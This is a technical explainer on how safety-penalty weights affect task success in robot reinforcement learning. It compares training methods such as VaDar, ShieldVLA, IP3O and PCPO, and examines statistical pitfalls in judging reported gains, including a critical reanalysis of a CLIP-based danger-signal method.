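Timeouts are the easiest sign to check. A robot tends to run out of time when the penalty is too heavy and to collide when it is too light, as the two groups of methods did at the gate. Timeouts at the end of training can have two causes, which the robot's earlier training record helps to distinguish. If the robot never reached the goal during training, it probably never learned how. If it often reached the goal but later began timing out under a constant weight, training led it away from a policy it already had, which suggests that stopping scores better.

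Path length distinguishes robots that stop from robots that wander. A path length near zero could mean that stopping is the best policy under the reward or that training was incomplete. A long path without progress suggests incomplete training, because wandering risks contact without earning the goal reward, unless the reward function also rewards movement, as it did at the gate.

Action entropy measures how varied a policy's choices are. For a policy that picks action a with probability P(a), it is −ΣP(a) ln P(a). A robot that moves or waits with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that waits 99% of the time has 0.06. If entropy collapses before the robot has succeeded more than a few times, the penalty has probably cut exploration short, but if it falls only after many successes, the robot had a chance to compare moving with waiting. This interpretation is based on the model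 of the beginner, not on a measurement in these experiments. Entropy can also stay high in a robot that moves randomly near its starting point, so it is most useful together with path length.

The most informative test is to start from a policy that can already do the task and continue training at the same weight. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) ran a similar test with a simulated arm that has to press a button in a box. They greatly increased the penalty for touching the rest of the box. An existing method then produced policies that avoided the button, with returns near zero. Their own method first searches for complete arm movements that work, then includes the best of them in the training data. All its policies pressed the button under the same penalty and earned a much higher return. Pressing the button was therefore still worthwhile, but the existing method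 had failed to discover how. Both methods train several policies to solve the task in different ways, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training or to navigation.

If a policy that can already do the task stops attempting it under a heavy safety weight, standing still probably earns more reward than trying to reach the goal, although unstable training could also cause the change.

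A designer can often tell whether a heavily penalised robot stopped because training failed, without training anything new. The designer measures p and c for a policy trained at a lighter weight, then compares pG with λc at the heavy weight. If pG is larger, stopping is not the best policy, so training failed. A similar calculation suggested that training was also at fault for the path planner that collapsed at a weight of 1.5. If pG is smaller, the test is inconclusive, because a more careful policy that nobody has trained yet might still outscore a motionless robot.

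## Training methods that tolerate a wider range of weights

In the beginner model, a robot with no initial skill stopped attempting the task at λ ≈ 2.7, although standing still did not become the best policy until λ = 30. The task and reward determine only the higher threshold, so a training method that tolerates heavy penalties better could make some of the weights between the two usable.

### Separate value estimates for task and safety

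In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods on the same simulated task at the same set of weights. A round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block across a flat surface onto a target, and neither may touch a fixed round obstacle nearby. At every step, the task reward r is 5 if the block is in place and −1 otherwise. The cost c is 1 during contact and falls to 0 over the 10 pixels around the obstacle, which makes it a dense safety term. The safety reward is −5c, multiplied by the weight λ.

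Both methods use soft actor-critic. Its critic estimates a value Q(s, a), the discounted future reward that the robot can expect after taking action a in state s, and the policy learns to choose actions with high values. To improve the critic, training moves each estimate towards a target, which is the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The usual method adds reward and penalty together first, so its target is

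y = r − 5λc + γQ(s′, a′)

VaDar, short for value disaggregation, has a separate target for each part:

y_task = min{r + γQ_task(s′, a′), 15}

y_safe = −5c + γQ_safe(s′, a′)

The method applies the weight λ only afterwards, when the policy learns to maximise Q_task + λQ_safe. Saxena and colleagues prove that with exact values this sum equals the combined value, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The two methods therefore have the same objective, apart from the cap of 15.

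The paper tests λ at 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and counts an episode as a success only if the block reaches the target without a collision. It reports learning curves but not exact success rates. At 0.1 and 1, the two methods ended with similar success. At 5 and 10, the combined method fell to almost zero, while VaDar declined moderately at 5 and still made some progress at 10. VaDar's results also varied less between seeds. Elsewhere, the paper claims that VaDar does better even at the combined method's best weight, but its description of the sweep suggests that any advantage is small. No run used λ = 0, so the sweep can't show whether adding the safety term raised success.

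The collapse at a weight of 5 was probably a failure of training. The obstacle never moves, so a skilled policy can presumably avoid it in most episodes, and standing still incurs a penalty of 1 per step. Both methods also began by imitating a policy that had learned to push the block without an obstacle, so they did not have to learn the task from scratch.

The likely reason is that a combined value becomes harder to estimate as λ grows. From one step to another, the task reward can vary by 6 and the weighted penalty by 5λ, which is 0.5 at λ = 0.1 but 50 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, a 12% error in the penalty is 6, as large as the difference between a finished and an unfinished task at that step. Training reduces the squared error, so the same relative error in the penalty counts 100 times as much at λ = 10 as at λ = 1, and training then does little to correct the critic's errors in the task part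 of the value.

In VaDar, neither target contains λ, so a large weight does not obscure the task estimate. But the policy still multiplies any error in Q_safe by λ, which may be why VaDar also got worse at λ = 5 and 10. Saxena and colleagues conjecture that keeping λ out of the targets explains why VaDar tolerates a wider range of weights, but they did not test this separately.

The cap on the task target is another possible explanation. Once the block is in place, the robot keeps earning 5 per step, for a discounted total of up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Capping the target at 15 may have helped by keeping the estimates within a narrow range. It did not help by lightening the penalty, because it makes the task worth less relative to safety. Only VaDar had the cap, and the sweep on this task did not vary it.

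Saxena and colleagues compared two training methods on long household tasks without a safety term. One estimated the value of each subgoal separately, and the other added the subgoal rewards together first. The method that added them first failed to learn the harder tasks. This makes it more plausible that SafeVLA outperformed FLaRe-RS partly because it estimated reward and cost separately, not only because its multiplier could change.

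### Switching between progress and recovery

*ShieldVLA* keeps the safety penalty out of most updates. During training, a second critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If it can, the policy learns only from the task reward; otherwise, the policy learns only to recover.

This safety critic starts from a margin m(s), which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. It does not add up margins over time but looks for the worst one ahead, assuming that the robot does its best to stay safe:

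Q_safe(s, a) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min{m(s), max Q_safe(s′, a′)}

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall too fast to stop. Its margin is still 1, but the best next action has a value of −0.2. With γ = 0.99, the current action gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.188, so the critic detects the problem before the robot touches anything.

The policy follows the task reward when Q_safe is above a threshold δ. Below δ, training shifts the action towards a higher Q_safe, with a strength set by a coefficient β that works like a Lagrange multiplier for a cost budget. β is still a safety weight, but it does not counteract the task reward in states where Q_safe is above δ. A large β therefore does not directly push the robot to stand still in open space, although updates from states below the threshold could still affect its behaviour there because one network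 controls every state.

The margin comes from a vision-and-language model that scores camera images on several hazards, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading for it. The researchers weighted these scores by hand and calibrated the total using each episode's label for whether anything unsafe happened. The finished policy runs without the vision-and-language model or the safety critic.

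The tests covered a simulated car that steers at constant speed (Dubins-VL), a wheeled robot that drives to a coloured ball (TurtleBot-Nav), the SafeVLA benchmark's object navigation and fetching tasks, and a robot arm that reaches past a cylinder (Franka-Reach). Success requires reaching the goal without any violation, so SafeVLA's figures here are lower than its plain success rates.

| Task | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
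|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Object navigation | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

*ShieldVLA* reports an average gain in success of 0.13, which matches the table. It also reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in the table average 47.5%, and the total cost falls by 55%. Each evaluation used 200 episodes. The standard deviation of ShieldVLA's success across three seeds was only 3 to 5 points, but the paper doesn't report one for SafeVLA. The 9-point gain in object navigation could still be due to chance, though the 20-point gain on TurtleBot-Nav is much less likely to be.

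An experiment on TurtleBot-Nav separates the effect of the safety critic from that of the switch. One version applied the same critic as an ordinary penalty in every state, with an adjustable multiplier, and had a success rate of 0.33 and a cost of 7.80. The critic alone nearly halved the cost compared with SafeVLA but did not raise success. Adding the switch raised success to 0.54 and lowered the cost slightly, to 6.90. This is the most direct evidence that limiting where the penalty applies protects task performance, though it comes from a single task.

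The switch to recovery also depends on a graded margin. When the researchers replaced the image scores with a signal of +1 for safe and −5 for a collision, success fell to 0.31 and cost to 2.80 on TurtleBot-Nav, while success fell to 0.25 and cost to 1.20 on Franka-Reach. They suggest that without a gradual warning, the switch happens too early, which fits the lower costs. But in fetching, the simpler signal gave higher success than the image scores (0.60 against 0.49), at a higher cost.

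The designer no longer chooses λ but has to choose δ, the cost budget, the limits on β and the weights of the hazard scores. The paper sweeps only δ, on Dubins-VL:

| Threshold δ | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 4.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | not given |

Cost falls steeply as δ rises, while success changes by no more than 9 points. The small peak at 0.05 could be due to chance. In the main comparison, which also used δ = 0.20, the success rate was 0.32 and the cost was 1.30, so results at the same setting differ by as much as those at neighbouring settings. Because the car cannot stop, the sweep can't show whether a high δ would make a robot freeze. A robot that must pass through a narrow gap might never learn to if δ classifies every state in the gap as unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that δ effectively has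 to be tuned by hand where unsafe events are very rare.

### Penalties that grow near the cost limit

Two methods from 2025 make the safety weight depend on how close the policy's average cost is to its limit. They calculate the penalty from the current cost estimate instead of letting a multiplier build up from past violations, and they begin to apply it before the policy reaches the limit.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call their method IP3O. Write x for the expected cost minus the limit, so that x is negative when the policy is safe enough. The penalty is η times

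- x, if x ≥ 0
- α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x < 0

This function is negative below the limit, so it rewards the policy for staying there, but the reward levels off at ηα. The policy is therefore rewarded hardly more for being far below the limit than for being moderately below it. This is meant to keep the policy from becoming so cautious that it never reaches the goal.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic penalty in their method, PCPO:

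- −(1/τ) log(−x), if x ≤ −1/τ²
- τx − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ, otherwise

The slope of each function is the effective safety weight, because it is the increase in loss per unit of cost. In IP3O, the slope is η exp(x/α) below the limit and η above it. In PCPO, it is 1/(τ|x|) until x reaches −1/τ², and τ after that. A hypothetical comparison uses λ = 5, η = 5 with α = 0.5, and τ = 5.

| Position relative to the limit | Fixed penalty | IP3O | PCPO |
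|---|---|---|---|
| 5 below | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 1 below | 5 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 below | 5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 below | 5 | 4.1 | 2 |
| At or above the limit | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With perfect training, a policy stops reducing its cost when the weight in effect equals the shadow price of cost. Let λ* be that price at the limit. If η is larger than λ*, the IP3O policy settles below the limit by at most α ln(η/λ*). With α = 0.5 and η ten times λ*, that is 1.15 units of cost. Multiplying η by another ten adds at most 1.15 more, whereas the same change to a fixed penalty could make standing still the best policy. (Hazra and colleagues state that any η of at least λ* gives exactly the constrained optimum, but by their own formula the policy stops slightly short of the limit.)

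In PCPO, the distance below the limit is at most 1/(τλ*) if τ is large enough. A larger τ therefore lets the policy move closer to the limit, while a larger λ has the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues observed this effect of τ in their experiments, where both return and cost rose with τ.

These calculations apply to trained policies. Early in training, a policy is usually far above the limit, where the full weight η or τ applies, and it may stop pursuing the goal just as it would under a fixed penalty.

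The navigation experiments compared methods by return and cost instead of success. Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on the goal and button tasks of Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. Its return was competitive with or higher than that of earlier methods, but at the chosen α of 0.1 the policies frequently exceeded the limit, and total violations were slightly above those of the best competing method. The researchers also varied the cost limit on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 and report that the policies met it across a range of values.

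Hazra and colleagues varied α and the cost limit in their ablation studies, but not η. They tested α on two running robots with speed limits, not on navigation tasks. At 0.1, rewards were higher but violations were frequent. Compliance was best at 0.5, and larger values added little. They used 0.1 for Safety Gymnasium, 0.5 for the running robots and 1.0 for a third group of tasks, so α may need tuning for each kind of task.

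Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the circle task of Safety Gymnasium with two kinds of robot. Its cost stayed below the limit throughout training, while the costs of four other methods fluctuated considerably. Its cost was similarly steady on the running tasks, where they used six seeds. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 450, PCPO had a cost of 432 ± 16 and a return of 3,747 ± 167. A standard method with a Lagrange multiplier had a cost of 515 ± 294 and a return of 3,303 ± 1,634.

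PCPO also gives the policy a bonus for actions that reduce cost when the policy is near the cost limit, so the designer must choose both τ and the bonus weight ω. Yang and colleagues varied both. They tested four values of τ on robots with speed limits and found that results varied little overall, but more in the harder environments. Neither these tests nor the α sweep for IP3O included a task with a destination, so they don't show whether either method lets a robot reach its goal over a wider range of settings.

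## How to tell a real gain from noise or a wrong explanation

Many of the gains in task success described so far are a few percentage points, measured on a handful of training runs. Such a gain may be due to chance, and even a real one may not come from the safety term credited with it. Two 2026 papers on the same method illustrate both problems. Three months after publishing their explanation, the researchers tested it and found no support for it.

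### Danger scores that gave no warning

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming (*Seeing Before Colliding*) added a signal from CLIP, a published model that rates how well an image matches a sentence, to driving policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier. Some sentences described good driving, and others described danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The good-driving score gives the policy a small bonus at every step. The danger score, averaged over a long stretch of training called an epoch, raises the multiplier. The simulator records a safety violation only when the car hits something, so they argued that the danger score would make the multiplier respond before a collision happened.

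Their strongest traffic result came from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They called an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit of 25. At medium difficulty, the method cut the share of catastrophic episodes from 41% to 26%. In September, Tetteh and Fleming published a new evaluation in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). The gain at medium difficulty disappeared, and a different one appeared on the hardest setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. Both papers compare training with and without the added signal, so neither tests a range of weights.

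| Setting | Catastrophe rate, June | Catastrophe rate, September | 95% interval for the September change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 points |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 points |

The September evaluation used 50 test episodes per training run instead of 20, and ten seeds instead of five on the hard setting. It also fixed the traffic, which the simulator had previously randomised at every restart, and started a new simulator for each episode so that one episode could not affect the next. The two evaluations also tested different policies, so comparing them cannot show which change removed the gain at medium difficulty.

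The June results were also supposed to come from unseen road scenarios. MetaDrive picks a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. Tetteh and Fleming noticed that with 100 scenarios, their test seeds, which began at 10,000, selected training scenarios, and they reported raising the number to 10,000 to prevent this. But dividing 10,000 by either 100 or 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0, so the test would have used scenarios 0 to 19 both before and after the change. The September paper acknowledges that all its test scenarios come from the training pool. It also says the earlier evaluation used 100 scenarios, which contradicts the 10,000 reported in June.

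### Testing the explanation

The simplest test was to check how much the danger score changed the multiplier. In the software, λ rises or falls according to

g = (J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

where c̄ is the average danger score, τ = 0.5 is a reference level and η₂ = 0.01 is the weight on the new term. On a simulated racing track, c̄ averaged 0.624, so the term added 0.01 × 0.124 = 0.00124. This has about the same effect as lowering the cost limit from 25 to 24.999. The usual gap between cost and limit was about 15, some 12,000 times as large.

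In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported that λ rose noticeably faster with the new term. They later recalculated λ from the training records of 189 runs, leaving out the term, and no run's λ changed by more than 0.00036. The June paper's appendix had already given reason for doubt, because three runs with the term had an average cost of 40.2 and three without it had 40.7. Of the 20 ways to divide these six runs into two groups of three, half give a difference at least as favourable to the method.

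The explanation would still be wrong with a larger η₂. Averaging over an epoch of 20,000 steps discards the order of events, so the multiplier could not change in response to a particular impending crash, even with a perfect collision detector.

The per-step scores might still have given a warning that averaging removed. The June evidence for this was a plot of a single episode in which the danger score rose before the cost. The September paper tested 180 episodes from each of two racing policies. It measured the probability that a step shortly before a contact had a higher score than a step with no contact coming up. A useless score would give 0.5. Across four versions of the score, six time horizons from 1 to 40 steps, and raw and standardised values, all 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. The paper did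 not repeat this test on MetaDrive.

Another June claim was that only the full method combined a substantial return with a cost inside the limit on the hardest racing track. But the recorded return included the CLIP bonus, which made up 63.50 of a final return of 63.83 in one version of the method. The full method had a return of 31.8 in training and 0.06 when tested without the bonus. In 1,000 test episodes from several methods, no car completed the first of the track's seven stages, and the methods with lower costs had them mostly because their cars drove less.

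On the same track, the full method could look safer or less safe depending on the baseline. Its catastrophe rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with matching training settings and 18.3% for an older baseline that made fewer policy updates.

### What remains of the gain

The drop from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hard setting passes these tests, although its cause is unknown. The term in the multiplier was too small to produce it, so the bonus for good driving is the remaining candidate. Retraining with two other sets of sentences gave rates of 22.2% and 20.4%, so the exact wording does not seem to matter. However, all three results are compared with the same ten baseline runs, and if those runs did unusually badly by chance, all three improvements are overstated.

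The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% without the method to 19.4% with it, but part of that drop comes from cars that did very little. Passive episodes, those with no cost and a return below 20, made up 28.6% of episodes with the method and 5.2% without it. These episodes cannot be catastrophic. Among the other episodes, the catastrophe rate was 33% without the method and 27% with it. If that rate had stayed at 33%, the extra passive episodes alone would have lowered the overall rate to about 24%, accounting for nearly 8 of the 12 points. But most of the passive episodes came from two seeds, while nine of the ten seeds had a lower catastrophe rate with the method, so passivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

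Tetteh and Fleming had also trained five other runs with the same settings for another purpose. Those runs had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, only 4 points below the baseline. Across all fifteen runs, the rate is about 22%, a reduction of 9 or 10 points. The method probably lowers the catastrophe rate in this setting, but by an uncertain amount and partly by making the car less active. Neither paper reports how often the cars reached their destinations on MetaDrive, so the effect on task success is unknown.

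### A weight applied when the robot acts

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, published in October, did run a sweep, but their weight has no effect on training. They took finished SafeVLA policies and the task-only versions of the same policies, and added a program that can replace the policy's chosen action. The program steps in when, for example, the robot is about to retry a move that has just failed. It then ranks the alternatives by

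log π(a) + ρ(a) + η_v z(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, ρ(a) is higher for actions with less immediate risk, and z(a) is lower for actions that the robot has recently repeated or that have just failed. The term z is a rough guide to whether the robot can still finish the task safely. The researchers tested its weight η_v at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with 160 to 200 episodes per setting. The table shows the change from a weight of 0 to the standard weight of 0.10, with 95% intervals in brackets.

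| Task and policy | Success, points | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-up, task-only | 0.00 | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.00) |
| Pick-up, SafeVLA | 0.00 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) |
| Object navigation, task-only | −3.00 (−6.00 to −0.50) | +1.09 (−0.67 to 2.96) |
| Object navigation, SafeVLA | −1.50 (−3.50 to 0.00) | −0.07 (−0.23 to 0.07) |
| Fetching, task-only | +1.16 (−1.74 to 4.07) | −0.54 (−1.57 to 0.20) |
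| Fetching, SafeVLA | 0.00 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.06) |

Violations fell in five of the six settings and cost fell in four, but all the intervals for both include zero. If the weight had no effect and violations were equally likely to rise or fall in each setting, they would still fall in at least five of the six 11% of the time (7 in 64). In the table, only the 3-point drop in object navigation success has an interval that excludes zero. Of the 18 intervals for success, cost and violations, an average of nearly one would exclude zero by chance, so this drop also needs confirmation.

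The complete program lowered average cost in all six settings, by between 1.9% and 57.5%, compared with the policy alone. The largest reduction was for the task-only policy in object navigation, but raising η_v from 0 to 0.10 had increased average cost there, so the reduction must have come from other parts of the program. Anyone comparing only the complete program with the policy alone would have wrongly attributed that reduction to z.

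Because the policies stay fixed, trying another weight requires no retraining. The sweep therefore doesn't show how a penalty affects learning, and the result for each setting comes from a single trained policy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their intervals leave out the variation that retraining would add. They also chose the program's settings using about 10% of the episodes they later reported, which may make the results slightly too favourable.

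### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a policy truly succeeds in 80% of episodes and a researcher tests it on 300. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The difference between two such policies, tested on separate episodes, has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is uncertain by about 6.4 points in each direction. SafeVLA's average lead of 3 points over FLaRe is well within that range.

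Testing every policy on the same episodes helps because a very easy or very hard episode then affects all of them equally. In the object-navigation setting where success fell by 3 points, the interval was 5.5 points wide. Using separate episodes for each weight would have made it about 16 points wide.

Picking the best of several weights tends to overstate its success rate. If five weights have the same true success rate and each measurement has a standard error of 2.3 points, the highest measured rate will be about 2.7 points above the true rate on average, and the gap between the highest and lowest will be about 5.4 points. The highest rate will fall on one of the three middle weights 60% of the time, which looks like a peak. There is a 12% chance that the measured rates will rise at every step to a middle weight and then fall at every step after it. Smoothing, which Spoor and colleagues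 used on their Safety Gymnasium curves, can make such noise look like a gradual trend.

These figures cover only the choice of test episodes. Training the same policy again with a different seed gives a different policy, and its true success rate may be several points higher or lower. Let σ be the standard deviation of true success rates between seeds, n the number of seeds, m the number of test episodes per seed and p the success rate. The standard error of the average is then

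√(σ²/n + p(1 − p)/(nm))

More test episodes shrink only the second part. The table takes σ as 5 points and p as 80%.

| Seeds per weight | Episodes per seed | Standard error | Uncertainty of a difference (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5.5 points | ±15.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points | ±13.9 points |
| 5 | 60 | 3.2 points | ±8.9 points |
| 5 | 300 | 2.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| 20 | 300 | 1.2 points | ±3.4 points |

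With one seed, testing on 10,000 episodes instead of 300 barely reduces the uncertainty. Spreading 300 episodes over five seeds reduces it by two-fifths. With only a few seeds, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than shown, because the researcher also has to estimate σ from those seeds.

In the hard MetaDrive setting, treating the 500 test episodes per method as independent would give the 12.2-point drop a standard error of 2.7 points. The spread between the ten seeds gives a standard error of about 5 points. Tetteh and Fleming based their interval on the seeds, which is why it is so wide.

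### A sweep that could establish a peak

A sweep meant to show that a moderate weight raises success should include a weight of zero, which the path planner and Safety Gymnasium sweeps lacked. The other weights should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, since the useful range is unknown and may span several powers of ten. That range can be roughly estimated from the weight above which standing still would outscore the policy trained with a weight of zero. For FLaRe in object navigation, this was about 0.07, so a suitable set would be 0, 0.0007, 0.002, 0.007, 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.7.

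A first round with five seeds at each of these eight weights takes 40 training runs. Every run should use the same number of training steps and policy updates, the same starting policy and the same rule for what happens on contact. With 300 test episodes per seed, the best of eight equally good weights would still score about 3.5 points above average by chance, so we can use this round to pick a promising weight but not to prove that it helps.

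The second round trains new policies at three weights: zero, the apparent best, and a heavier one at which success seemed to fall. It needs new seeds and test episodes because the apparent best weight was chosen partly from results on the old ones. With 20 seeds per weight, this round takes 60 more runs and would detect a true 5-point gain about four times in five if σ is again 5 points. The two rounds take 100 runs in total, fewer than the 250 that Spoor and colleagues used on each task.

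The results should give the success rate and the safe success rate separately, since either can rise without the other. They should also include collisions, timeouts and distance travelled. The reported return should exclude the safety penalty and any bonus added for training.

Explaining why success peaks at a particular weight takes further measurements. If the proposed reason is that fewer robots get stuck, the researcher can set the weight to zero and free stuck robots another way, for instance with a collision guard like that of Pham and colleagues. If success then matches success at the best weight, the result supports the explanation. If the penalty still raises success by as much as before with the guard in place, something else is responsible.
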